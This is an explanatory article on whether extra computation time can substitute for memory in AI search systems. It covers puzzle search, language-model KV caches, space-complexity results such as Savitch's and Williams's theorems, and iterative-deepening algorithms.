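# Whether extra computation time can substitute for memory in AI systems that search

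## What counts as time and what counts as memory in a search?

In artificial intelligence, search means finding an answer by generating and testing candidates, such as moves in a game, steps of a plan, proofs or whole programs. A search takes time and needs memory for its intermediate results. Programmers can often reduce one by using more of the other, because a program can either store a result or recompute it when needed. For AI systems, the open question is how far this trade goes, and in particular whether a system with a fixed amount of memory can match one with more memory by running longer.

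The 8-puzzle is a small example of the trade between time and memory. Eight numbered tiles sit in a 3-by-3 grid with one blank space, and the player puts the tiles in order by sliding adjacent ones into the blank. In *Full State-Space Visualisation of the 8-Puzzle*, Frank and Kawanishi (2026) computed all 181,440 arrangements that legal moves can reach, which are joined by 241,920 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests language models on the same puzzle, reports that the longest optimal solution takes 31 moves.

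*Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* (Korf, 1985) describes such a problem by its states (here the arrangements of the tiles), the operators that turn one state into another, a starting state and a goal. The depth of a problem is the number of moves in its shortest solution. The branching factor is the average number of options at each step. A state of the 8-puzzle has 2.67 legal moves on average, and after the first step one of them undoes the previous move.

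Suppose a program stores every position it has seen and discards repeats, as breadth-first search does. It never has to examine more than 181,440 positions, but it may have to store all of them. In course measurements from the University of Minnesota Duluth, breadth-first search went through all 181,440 positions on a puzzle 30 moves deep. It ran out of memory on a 33-move instance of the 15-puzzle, the 4-by-4 version.

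A second program stores only its current path, as depth-first search does, so it needs to hold only thirty moves. It makes moves up to a set limit, then backs up and tries the next alternative. Because it keeps no record of other paths, it cannot recognise a position it has already reached by another route, and it searches everything beyond that position again. Edelkamp and Korf (1998), in *The Branching Factor of Regular Search Spaces*, calculated how fast the number of move sequences grows. Even when moves that undo the previous one are excluded, the branching factor of the 8-puzzle alternates between 1.5 and 2, so the number of sequences triples every two moves. There are therefore well over ten million sequences of thirty moves, although the puzzle has only 181,440 positions.

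### Operations and serial steps

Korf measures a search's time by the number of states it expands. More generally, time is the number of operations a system carries out. This count is a better basis for comparison than seconds because it does not depend on the machine's speed.

A count of operations doesn't show whether they can run at the same time. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but a hard puzzle requires a long chain of deductions in order because each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles together may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no network of reasonable size and small depth can solve it in general. It is widely believed, but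 not proved, that some problems with efficient algorithms are inherently serial. The classification concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances that come up in practice.

Most of the path-only search of the 8-puzzle can be done in parallel. A thousand machines could each try a different set of opening moves, but each would need room for its own path, so together they would use a thousand times the working memory of one machine. A single machine that ran a thousand times longer would need no extra memory. Extra computation done in parallel can therefore add memory as well as time, even when the number of operations is the same.

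### Four things called memory

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (Communications of the ACM) that a machine can reuse a memory cell but not the time an operation took. This is why a very long search can fit into a small memory. It is less obvious which memory has to be small, because the word covers several things.

Working memory is the rewritable storage that a system uses while it solves one problem. In the puzzle programs, it holds the positions already seen or the current path. The input is the problem, such as the starting arrangement of a puzzle. Theorists usually don't count the input as working memory, and they let the machine read it any number of times but not write over it. Leaving it out makes a large difference when the input is long, because some algorithms need only enough working memory to keep track of a few places in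 it.

Stored knowledge is whatever the system has before the problem arrives, such as a precomputed table or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training has fixed). In the 8-puzzle, a table with the distance to the goal for all 181,440 positions would nearly eliminate search, since a program could always move to a neighbouring position with a smaller distance, but someone would have to compute the table beforehand. Much less knowledge can also change the result. The Duluth measurements include two runs of A*, a search that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to choose which position to examine next. On the 33-move 15-puzzle that breadth-first search failed to solve, A* listed 8,904,578 positions when it estimated distance by counting misplaced tiles, and 8,009 when it added up how far each tile was from its place. A comparison of time against memory is therefore fair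 only if both systems have the same knowledge.

External storage is a disk, a database or a file of notes outside the system's main memory. It counts as stored knowledge or input if the system can only read it, and as slow working memory if the system can also write to it during the search.

A system has bounded state if its working memory cannot grow, however long it runs. The path-only program with a fixed depth limit is one example. Such a system has a finite number of configurations and, as Korf points out, must either stop or loop once it has gone through all of them. The definition applies to the whole system, so a program that can write to an unlimited disk does not have bounded state.

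### The exchange rate

Compute-only scaling means giving a system more operations while its memory stays the same. The exchange rate is the factor by which time must increase to keep performance equal after a given cut in memory. On a 30-move 8-puzzle, storing the path instead of the positions cuts memory from as many as 181,440 entries to about 30, a factor of roughly 6,000. In the worst case, it also multiplies the number of steps by at least fifty, so the trade is worthwhile only when memory is scarce.

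The exchange rate varies even within one puzzle. The shortest loop of moves back to an earlier position has length twelve (three tiles going round a 2-by-2 square), so different routes cannot meet before the sixth move. Until then, the stored positions save nothing and the exchange rate is about one. The rate rises as the solution gets deeper and more routes meet, so a rate measured on easy problems may be far too low for hard ones.

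Claims that more time can replace memory often mix three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a program with less memory can find the answer at all. A path-only program with room for ten moves will not find a 30-move solution even if it runs for a year. The second is how much time the search takes, and the exchange rate applies to this question. The third is how much further the program can search if its time doubles. The number of sequences in the 8-puzzle triples every two moves, so each doubling lets a path-only program look about one and a quarter moves further ahead. A problem can therefore be solvable in principle with a small memory but still need many more doublings of time than are practical.

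### How a language model fits the scheme

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token, appends it to the text, and uses the longer text to produce the next. Its weights count as stored knowledge, and the user's prompt counts as input. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can read when it produces the next one.

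Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is working memory, because the model writes down partial results and reads them later. It also adds time. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, and Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of the chain of thought to the serial steps it adds, since each token depends on those before it. A model that reasons for longer therefore normally gets more time and more memory together. Further tokens add time alone only once the text has filled the context window. A rule must then decide which tokens to keep, which is called context management. One method keeps the first few tokens and the most recent stretch and discards the middle. The model then has bounded state, unless it can also write to files.

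The gains from letting models "think" are therefore not by themselves evidence for compute-only scaling. Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to 'Think'?*, written when OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3 were new, describes several techniques under the name test-time compute. Some lengthen the chain of thought, while others generate many answers and use a separate program to check them and pick one. One method raised the response time from five seconds to five minutes. The researcher Jacob Andreas told the magazine that the techniques had little in common besides extra computation. They also differ in how they use memory. A system that generates its answers one after another needs to store only the current attempt and the best so far, while a longer chain of thought takes up more of the context window with every token.

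On the hardware, the working memory of a language model takes the form of the KV cache. To produce a token, the model needs certain intermediate values, the keys and values, for every earlier token in view. It stores them so as not to compute them again at each step. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens.

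The 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. For Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB of cache, compared with 140 GB for the weights. In smaller models the cache can be larger than the weights. *PackKV* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that needs 50 GB of cache for 100,000 tokens and 14 GB for its weights. Newer designs store less per token, but according to Singh the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

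A token itself fits into a few bytes. The rest of those 327,680 bytes can be computed from the text and the weights, so the model can take extra time to rebuild a deleted cache as long as the whole text is still in view. Deleting the text, however, loses information. Engineers already weigh storing the cache against recomputing it. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) sets up a benchmark that times three ways of getting a cache back: loading it from the host computer's main memory, loading it from disk, and computing it afresh.

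### Capacity and bandwidth

Memory capacity is how much data a memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is how much it can pass to the processor per second. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives an example where capacity is scarce. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of fast memory. The weights of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, take up about 64 GB, which leaves 16 GB for KV caches. Each request of 8,000 tokens needs 2 GB of cache, so the chip can serve eight requests at a time. To serve more, it has to discard caches and recompute them later.

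Bandwidth is scarce on the same chip for a different reason. According to Singh, the H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. A model writing text for one user performs about one operation per byte. Reading 64 GB of weights takes about 19 milliseconds, which limits that user to around fifty tokens per second when the model writes them one at a time, however fast the arithmetic. Users served together can share each read of the weights, but the chip still has to read each user's cache separately.

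Low bandwidth delays an answer without changing which answers are possible, so bandwidth counts as time, while capacity, which limits what a system can keep, counts as memory. The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth still affects the exchange rate between time and memory, because recomputing data can take less time or energy than fetching it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. *XQuant* (2025) proposes to exploit this gap by recomputing part of the cache instead of storing it.

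Forecasters of AI capability have a practical reason to separate time from memory, because the two can grow at different rates. Many forecasts start from the growth of computing power and treat it as one quantity, the number of operations. Liu and colleagues observe that research on scaling also commonly reports computation as a single figure, without distinguishing serial from parallel work. *XQuant* reports that peak arithmetic performance has grown by orders of magnitude more than memory capacity and bandwidth. If that continues, each new generation of hardware will bring AI systems closer to compute-only scaling. A forecast fitted to years in which models gained both time and memory will then hold only where the exchange rate is low enough for the extra operations to make up for the missing memory.

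## How far can unlimited time take a fixed memory?

A deterministic machine with fixed memory must eventually halt or loop, and the size of its memory limits how long that can take. A machine with S bits of memory has at most 2^S configurations, and each configuration leads to exactly one next configuration. If a configuration recurs, the machine repeats everything it did after the first occurrence and loops forever. A machine that halts must therefore do so within 2^S steps, so allowing more time than that achieves nothing.

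Suppose a machine performs a billion steps per second. With 30 bits of memory, it has about 1.07 billion configurations and can run through them all in about a second. With 100 bits, it has about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take 4 × 10^13 years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. The limit therefore matters in practice only for extremely small memories. A laptop with 16 GB has more than 10^11 bits, so no feasible running time comes near its limit.

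The S bits must include everything that the machine can change. Theorists usually work with the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose finite control reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes, moving at most one cell along each tape per step. For a machine with a read-only input of n symbols and a work tape of g cells, *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) puts the limit at (n + 2) × a^g × g × q steps, where a is the number of tape symbols and q is the number of states of the control. The factors n + 2 and g are the numbers of possible positions on the input and the work tape. Almost all the growth comes from a^g, the number of possible work-tape contents.

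### Random bits and changing environments

A machine that tosses coins can return to a configuration and leave it by a different route, so a repeated configuration no longer proves that the machine is stuck in a loop. For example, a machine that tosses a coin until it gets 30 heads in a row needs only five bits of memory to count from 0 to 30. It takes about 2.1 billion tosses on average, whereas a deterministic machine with five bits halts within 32 steps or never.

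The coins lengthen the run without adding memory, because each toss is lost unless the machine stores it. *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs* (2026) distinguishes these fresh random bits from a random tape that the machine can reread, which works like extra input. According to the same paper, OpenAI has announced a proof that deterministic machines with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length can solve everything that coin-tossing machines with that much memory can solve in polynomial time. If the proof holds, fresh bits save at most a constant factor of memory in that setting.

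A changing environment also breaks the argument. A robot can return to the same internal configuration, receive different signals and act differently. Only the combined state of the robot and its surroundings has to repeat. The robot's memory still limits what it can learn from experience. With S bits, it can distinguish at most 2^S histories, because it treats two histories alike if they leave it in the same configuration. If it can also leave marks in its surroundings and read them later, the surroundings become external storage, and its total memory is no longer limited to S bits.

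### What more memory adds

Theorists call working memory space, and they measure how it grows with the length n of the input. Stearns, Hartmanis and Lewis proved the space hierarchy theorem in 1965. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) uses a form of it that applies to two amounts of space, s(n) and s′(n), when both are at least n and a machine can mark out both. If s′(n) becomes a vanishing fraction of s(n) as n grows, then some problem is solvable in space s(n) but not in space s′(n). This holds however long the machine with less space runs, so unlimited time cannot make up for missing memory on every problem.

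The proof constructs a problem that no machine with less memory can solve. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* gives a version in which a large machine receives an input of length n, marks off its memory and works out the description of the nth machine on a list of all machines. It simulates that machine on the same input and gives the opposite answer. The simulated machine might loop forever, so the large machine counts the simulated steps and stops once they exceed the number of possible configurations, since a machine that runs longer than that never halts. Every smaller machine is on the list, so each gives at least one wrong answer to the problem that the large machine solves.

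A problem built for this purpose is artificial, and the theorem does not show which everyday problems need the extra memory. Many everyday problems need only a modest amount. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, with no separate limit on time. It contains P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, because a machine cannot fill more memory cells than it has steps. It also contains every search whose candidates have polynomial length and are quick to check, because the machine can go through the candidates in order and store only the current one. Two-player games that end within a polynomial number of moves are also in PSPACE, since a program can explore the tree of moves while storing only the current line of play.

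For search, then, a fairly small memory is enough to find an answer eventually, but it may take a very long time. If a candidate consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2^100 candidates, and trying them all at a billion per second again takes 4 × 10^13 years. Williams notes that researchers widely believe some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

### Collisions and checkpoints

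The hierarchy theorem and PSPACE concern which problems can be solved at all. Among solvable problems, the extra time needed to save memory varies enormously. Searching for a collision, meaning two different inputs to a function that give the same output, is one of the problems where it is smallest. Suppose a function f turns one 64-bit number into another in a way that looks random. The obvious way to find a collision is to start with any number, apply f repeatedly, and store every result until one repeats. There are 2^64 possible values, but a repeat usually comes after about 2^32 of them, because 2^32 values already form about 2^63 pairs. Storing them takes 34 GB.

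Robert Floyd's cycle-finding method needs only two or three stored numbers. The sequence of values has a tail that leads into a loop, for the same reason that a machine with bounded state must loop. Two markers start at the beginning, and in each round the slow marker advances one value and the fast marker advances two. Once both are in the loop, the fast marker gains one place per round until it lands on the slow one. The program then returns one marker to the start and moves both one value at a time until they meet where the tail joins the loop. The two values just before the meeting point, one on the tail and one in the loop, are the collision, because they are different and f sends both to the same result.

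If the storing method finds its repeat after r steps, Floyd's markers meet within r rounds of three applications of f each, and the second stage adds at most 2r more applications. Floyd's method therefore takes less than five times as many steps, while cutting memory from billions of numbers to a handful. In 1975 John Pollard based a method for factoring integers on the same idea. The increase in time is so small because each value depends only on the one before it, so a single stored number is enough to regenerate everything that follows. An arbitrary list of data has no such rule, so a program that searches one for repeats can take far longer with less memory.

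Recovering the states of a computation in reverse order also takes little extra time for the memory it saves. Suppose a program has run for 10,000 steps and now needs its states from last to first. Training a neural network requires something like this, because the standard method works back from the last layer and needs every layer's output. The program could store all 10,000 states, or it could store only 100 checkpoints, one every hundred steps. With checkpoints, it starts from the last one, recomputes and stores the hundred states that follow, and uses them in reverse. It then discards them and repeats the process from the previous checkpoint. This keeps at most about 200 states in memory at any time, and the program carries out each step twice.

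The spacing of one hundred is the best choice for this scheme. With a checkpoint every k steps, the program stores 10,000/k checkpoints and up to k recomputed states, and the sum is smallest when k is the square root of 10,000. To reduce memory further, a program can store the state at the midpoint, walk back through the second half, and then walk back through the first half, dividing each half in the same way. It then needs only about 14 stored states, but about 66,000 steps. Going from 10,000 states to 200 doubles the time, and going from 200 to 14 roughly triples it.

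### Savitch's midpoints

Walter Savitch found in 1970 that dividing a problem at its midpoint also works when the program does not know the path. Suppose the program must decide whether any path leads from A to B in a network of 1,000 nodes. If one exists, the shortest has at most 999 steps, so the program only needs to look for a path of up to 1,024. Such a path has a midpoint M that is at most 512 steps from A and at most 512 steps from B. The program tries each of the 1,000 nodes as M. For each, it checks the first half, erases that work and reuses the same memory to check the second half. It checks each half in the same way, dividing again until only single steps remain.

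Halving 1,024 ten times gives 1, so the program never has to store more than ten midpoints. Each midpoint takes 10 bits, plus one bit to record which half the program is checking, so ten midpoints take 110 bits. The time for a path of length d satisfies T(d) = 2N × T(d/2), where N is the number of nodes, because the program tries N midpoints and checks two halves for each. With N = 1,000 and ten levels, the total is 2,000^10, or about 10^33 operations.

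Breadth-first search answers the same question with about a million operations. It needs about 11,000 bits to store one visited bit per node and a queue of up to 1,000 nodes. Savitch's method uses a hundredth of that memory but takes 10^27 times as long. At a billion operations per second, breadth-first search takes a millisecond and Savitch's method takes about 3 × 10^16 years. Its running time is close to the maximum its memory allows, since 110 bits have only about 1.3 × 10^33 configurations.

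On small puzzles, Savitch's method is also a poor way to save memory. Every position of the 8-puzzle is within 31 moves of the goal, so the method needs to store only five midpoints of 18 bits each, or 90 bits in total, but its recursion takes up to 6 × 10^27 operations. The path-only program from the previous section can store a 31-move path in 62 bits and has only tens of millions of sequences to try. Savitch's method uses less memory when solutions are extremely long. If the shortest solution is a billion moves long, it has to store thirty midpoints, while a path-only program has to store a billion moves.

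The number of midpoints and the size of each both grow with the logarithm of N, so the memory grows with the square of that logarithm. Savitch used this to prove a general theorem about nondeterministic machines, which are imaginary machines that always guess the right move if there is one. If such a machine can solve a problem in space s, a deterministic machine can solve it in space proportional to s². The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so the ability to guess adds no new problems to PSPACE.

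### Pebbling and the 1977 bound

Checkpoints suit a computation in which each step depends only on the one before. In most programs, a result can depend on several earlier results and be used in several later ones. Theorists draw such a program as a graph, with a node for each intermediate result and an arrow to every result that uses it, and play a game with pebbles on it. A pebble on a node means that its result is in memory. The player may remove a pebble at any time, but may place one on a node only if all the nodes with arrows into it have pebbles. The aim is to put a pebble on the final node. The memory used is the largest number of pebbles on the graph at once, and the time is the number of placements.

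A knockout tournament with 1,024 entrants is an easy graph to pebble. Each winner goes into only one later match, so the player can finish one half of the draw, keep a single pebble on its winner and then start on the other half. Twelve pebbles are enough, and no match has to be played twice. Graphs in which many later steps use the same result are harder. The player must either keep a pebble on that result for a long time or recompute it, which may require other results whose pebbles have since been removed.

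Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved in 1977 that some memory can always be saved on multitape Turing machines, which have a fixed number of tapes, each with its own head. They cut a run of t steps into blocks of b steps, which gives a graph of t/b nodes with only a few arrows into each. Any such graph with m nodes needs at most about m/log m pebbles. Each pebble stands for about b cells of tape, so the memory comes to roughly t/log(t/b). A suitable choice of b makes this O(t/log t), meaning at most t/log t up to a constant factor. Adleman and Loui later gave a different proof in *Space-Bounded Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, and other researchers extended the result to nearly all common models of computation.

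Ignoring constant factors, a run of 10^12 steps then needs about 2.5 × 10^10 cells, a 40-fold saving. Some graphs need about m/log m pebbles, so no better pebbling strategy could improve the bound in general. According to Williams, researchers came to believe that no simulation could run t steps in t^(1−ε) cells for any fixed ε above zero. Michael Sipser, and later Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson, proved theorems about randomness that assumed this.

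### Williams's theorem, step by step

Williams refuted the assumption in 2025 by proving that O(√(t log t)) space is enough to simulate any multitape Turing machine that runs for t steps, where t is at least the length of the input. Ignoring constant factors, a run of 10^12 steps needs about 6.3 million cells under this bound, compared with 25 billion under the 1977 bound.

Williams's proof starts with the same blocks, dividing the run into t/b time blocks of b steps and each tape into tape blocks of b cells. A lemma by Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant lets him assume that a head crosses from one tape block to another only at the end of a time block, so the machine works on just one tape block per tape during each time block. To simulate a time block, the simulator needs only the machine's state at the end of the previous time block and the contents of each of those tape blocks when the machine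 last left it.

The simulator does not have a list of those earlier time blocks in advance. They depend on where the heads have gone, and a full list of the dependencies would take too much memory. Williams observes that the simulator needs only one piece of information for each tape and each time block: whether the head then moves one tape block left, moves one right or stays. That takes a constant number of bits per time block. The simulator tries every possible sequence of these movements. If a sequence is wrong, a head's movement in some simulated time block fails to match it, which produces a failure signal. The signal passes through all later results to the end, and the simulator moves on to the next sequence.

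With the dependencies fixed, Williams represents the run as a tree. The root is the last time block, which contains the answer. Each block's children are the blocks whose results it uses, and the leaves are the input and the blank tape. A block that several others use appears in many places, so the tree is exponentially large. The simulator never stores the tree, because it can compute any node's children when needed.

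The question is now one of tree evaluation, a problem that Stephen Cook and four colleagues introduced in 2012. Every leaf of a tree holds a string of b bits, every other node has a function that turns its children's strings into a new one, and the task is to find the string at the root. The obvious method works down one branch at a time and stores strings of b bits at each level, so a tree of height h takes space proportional to b × h. Here h is about t/b, so the space is proportional to t and the method saves nothing. Cook and his colleagues expected that no method could do much better, and hoped to use this to prove that some polynomial-time problems need more than logarithmic space.

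James Cook and Ian Mertz found a better method in 2024. The obvious method gives each level of the tree its own memory, because a computation at one level has to keep some strings while the computations below it run. Cook and Mertz let all levels share the same few registers, even though these are already full of values that other levels still need. Their method adds new values to the old contents and later subtracts them.

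For example, two registers might hold 7 and 3, which belong to another part of the computation. The current node's children have the values 2 and 5, and the node's function multiplies them. The program can add a child's value to a register or subtract it, but has no room to store the values separately. With both values added, the registers hold 9 and 8, whose product is 72. With only the first added, the product is 9 × 3 = 27; with only the second, 7 × 8 = 56; and with neither, 7 × 3 = 21. Combining these gives 72 − 27 − 56 + 21 = 10, which is 2 × 5, because the old contents cancel out. The registers again hold 7 and 3. The program keeps only a running total, which it adds to a third register that may itself have been full.

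Cook and Mertz do this for arbitrary functions. They rewrite each node's function as a polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. For successive powers of a suitable field element, the program multiplies the old register contents by the power, adds the children's values, evaluates the polynomial and adds the result to a running sum. In the sum, every term containing old contents cancels, which leaves only the polynomial's value at the children's values. To add a child's value to a register, the program calls the same procedure one level down, which restores the other registers before it finishes. For each level, the program has to store only which child it is working on and how far the sum has got. With a constant number of children per node, this takes about log b bits per level instead of b.

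The total space is therefore O(b + h log b), or O(b + (t/b) log b) in Williams's trees. As blocks get longer, the first term grows and the second shrinks. The two balance when b is about √(t log t), which gives the theorem. A computation of 10^12 steps then divides into about 160,000 time blocks of 6.3 million steps each. The obvious method might have to store a block of 6.3 million cells for each of 160,000 levels. Cook and Mertz's method stores a few such blocks and about 23 bits per level.

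Williams thinks it was lucky that Cook and Mertz found their algorithm before he found his reduction. He suspects that if the reduction had come first, researchers would have seen it as a barrier, because it would have shown that a good algorithm for tree evaluation must break a bound that had stood for fifty years. They might then have stopped looking for such an algorithm.

### The price in time and the limits of the model

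The simulation saves memory but takes exponential time. To evaluate the polynomial of a single node, the algorithm sums over all possible contents of the node's input blocks, and there are at least 2^b of these when each block has b bits. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, give the running time of the whole simulation as 2^O(√(t log t)). A run of a million steps takes a millisecond at a billion steps per second, but simulating it would take on the order of 2^4,500 steps, a number with more than 1,300 digits. Like Savitch's recursion, the simulation uses almost as many steps as its memory has configurations.

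Williams leaves open whether a milder trade exists that saves less memory but takes much less time. The obstacle is evaluating the polynomials. This is also an obstacle to reducing the memory further by applying the theorem to its own blocks, because the algorithm needs each block's polynomial as well as a simulation of its b steps.

Even with a faster algorithm, many programs would gain nothing. A computer that performs a billion steps per second for a year carries out about 3 × 10^16 steps, for which √(t log t) is about 1.3 billion bits, or 160 MB. The theorem doesn't help a program that already fits into 160 MB, and many long searches fit, since a program can run for a year without storing much. The theorem guarantees a saving only for programs that use a lot of memory relative to their running time.

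The result also does not cover ordinary computers. Real programs have random access, so they can jump to any memory address in one step, whereas the head of a Turing machine moves one cell at a time. The proof relies on this slow movement, which ensures that b steps touch only a few blocks. With random access, b steps can touch b widely separated places, and even the record of which steps depend on which becomes too large to store. Williams's result does extend to programs whose sequence of memory accesses does not depend on the data and is easy to compute in advance. These include Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates with fixed wiring. A circuit of s gates can be evaluated in space of only about √s, times some power of log s. For machines whose tapes are d-dimensional grids, the bound weakens to (t log t)^(1−1/(d+1)), or roughly t^(2/3) in two dimensions.

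The theorem is mainly useful in proofs. Combined with the space hierarchy theorem, it shows that some problems solvable in space n take a multitape machine nearly n² steps. If all problems solvable in space n took much less time, Williams's simulation would solve them in less than n space, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. *Pushdown Reachability Requires N^2 Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) reports that Michael Wehar has used this argument to prove a nearly quadratic lower bound on the time needed for a more natural problem, deciding whether a given list of finite automata (machines with a fixed set of states and no other memory) all accept some common input. Reducing the space needed to simulate t steps from about t^(1/2) to t^ε for every ε above zero would prove that P and PSPACE differ.

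### Extensions since 2025

For circuits, *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) reduced the space to O(√(s log s)) by going from the circuit to tree evaluation without a Turing machine in between. The factor √(log t) in Williams's bound has proved harder to remove. The title of *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression* (2025) claims a bound without it, but Majumdar (2026) and Henzinger and colleagues (2026) still gave Williams's bound with the factor as the known result. Williams points out that solving tree evaluation in logarithmic space would remove the factor.

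Henzinger and colleagues remove it with a different tradeoff. Their machine has O(√t) cells of ordinary memory and a much larger catalytic memory, which is full of other data when the computation starts. The machine may change this data while it works but must restore all of it by the end, much as Cook and Mertz do with their registers. The running time falls to 2^O(√t), which is still exponential, and the catalytic memory has to be larger than any polynomial in t.

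OpenAI may have made the first substantial progress on random-access computers. Henzinger and colleagues describe an OpenAI manuscript with a method for simulating t steps of a one-tape machine in space of about t^(2/5). The previous record, set in 1968, was √t. A one-tape machine can imitate t steps of a random-access computer in about t² steps, so the result would give random-access computers a bound of about t^(4/5). The best earlier bound was t/log t. For 10^12 steps, t^(4/5) is 4 × 10^9 and t/log t is 2.5 × 10^10, but the new bound also includes a factor that is a power of log t, which could cancel the difference at this size. Williams has also announced generalisations beyond multitape machines, in joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that his *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (2026) lists as still to appear.

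Randomised programs and open-ended searches need a different method. Recomputation works only if a block gives the same result every time, and a block that tosses new coins may not. Storing the coin tosses takes up to t bits, which cancels the saving. Ben Daniel instead counts the sequences of coin tosses that lead to acceptance, without replaying any one of them, and obtains space O(t/√(log t)) (*Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, 2026). The same bound covers quantum and nondeterministic machines. Simulating a nondeterministic machine amounts to deciding whether any sequence of t choices in a search succeeds. For 10^12 steps, the saving is a factor of about six.

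The method depends on algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic posted in October 2026. If the algorithms are correct, they refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that certain logical puzzles with n variables take time exponential in n. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI reports that its proof has passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* adds that a group that includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis is examining the result at OpenAI's request. Ben Daniel's bound uses Anthropic's version, which no referee has reviewed, though Ben Daniel checked some of the steps the bound needs.

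Ben Daniel also shows why this approach is unlikely to yield much more. Exact counting in space t^(1−ε) would refute an even weaker form of the hypothesis. Simulating randomised programs in anything close to √t space would therefore have to rely on such programs answering correctly for a clear majority of coin-toss sequences, a property that exact counting does not need.

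## How do search algorithms manage with little memory?

Savitch's recursion uses hardly any memory but is far too slow for practical use. Practical programs use more memory, storing one path instead of a few midpoints. Storing only one path takes about a tenth more time than a search with ample memory on some problems, and more than a billion times as long on others.

### Iterative deepening

Breadth-first search examines every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on, so the first solution it finds is a shortest one. But it has to store each level to generate the next, and with a branching factor of 10, the tenth level has 10 billion states. In Korf's example, a program that generates a million states per minute and needs one word of memory for each fills a million-word memory in one minute.

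Depth-first search saves memory by storing only the current path, but it needs a depth limit, and the length of the solution is usually unknown. If the limit is too low, the program finds no solution. If it is too high, the program spends time on needlessly long sequences and may return a longer solution than necessary.

Iterative deepening runs depth-first search repeatedly with limits of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and discards everything between one pass and the next. It finishes each depth before it goes deeper, so it finds a shortest solution, as breadth-first search does. The repetition looks wasteful, but the shallow levels are small compared with the last one. With a branching factor of 10, a tree of depth 5 has

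1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 nodes,

where each node stands for one sequence of moves. Iterative deepening makes six passes over it, which come to

1 + 11 + 111 + 1,111 + 11,111 + 111,111 = 123,456 nodes.

That is 11% more work, and the program stores five moves instead of 100,000 states.

With a branching factor of b, each pass is about b times as large as the one before. If the last pass has N nodes, all the passes together have about N × (1 + 1/b + 1/b² + …) nodes, which equals N × b/(b − 1). The overhead factor, b/(b − 1), is 10/9 when b is 10 and 2 when b is 2. It becomes large only when b is close to 1. In a single chain of d states, where b is 1, the passes take about d²/2 steps in total.

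Korf proved that no brute-force tree search can improve on the time or memory use of iterative deepening by more than a constant factor. A brute-force search uses only the start state, the possible moves and a test for the goal. If it skipped a state at depth d, the only solution could be there, so it must examine about b^d states, where b is the number of moves from each state. A program that takes b^d steps needs at least d × log b bits of memory to have a different configuration at each step. Iterative deepening uses about that much memory.

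### Iterative-deepening A*

For each state, A* adds the number of moves made so far, g, to an estimate of the remaining distance, h, called a heuristic. It expands the state with the lowest sum, f = g + h, and stores every state it generates. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* finds a shortest solution. The usual heuristic for sliding-tile puzzles is the Manhattan distance, which adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place. It never overestimates, because each move shifts one tile by one square.

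Korf's iterative-deepening A*, or IDA*, combines this estimate with depth-first search. The program sets a limit on f, initially equal to the estimate for the starting state. It searches depth-first, backing up whenever f exceeds the limit and recording the smallest value of f that exceeded it. If a pass ends without finding the goal, that value becomes the new limit and the program restarts from the starting state. In the 15-puzzle, each move changes the Manhattan distance by exactly one, so f stays the same or rises by two. If the estimate is 37 moves and the shortest solution takes 53, IDA* makes nine passes, with the limit rising by two each time from 37 to 53.

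Korf tried A* and IDA* on 100 random 15-puzzle positions. A* ran out of memory after about 30,000 nodes and solved none. IDA* solved all 100, in a median time of 30 minutes. It generated more than 1.5 million nodes per minute, so the median position took at least 45 million nodes, or about 1,500 times as many as A* could store. IDA* also spent less time on each node than A*, because it had no lists to keep in order.

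A laptop could now store 45 million nodes in a gigabyte or two, but larger puzzles still take too long to solve. Holte, in *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, cites Korf's estimate that IDA* with the Manhattan distance would need 7,600 years to solve one instance of the 5-by-5 puzzle.

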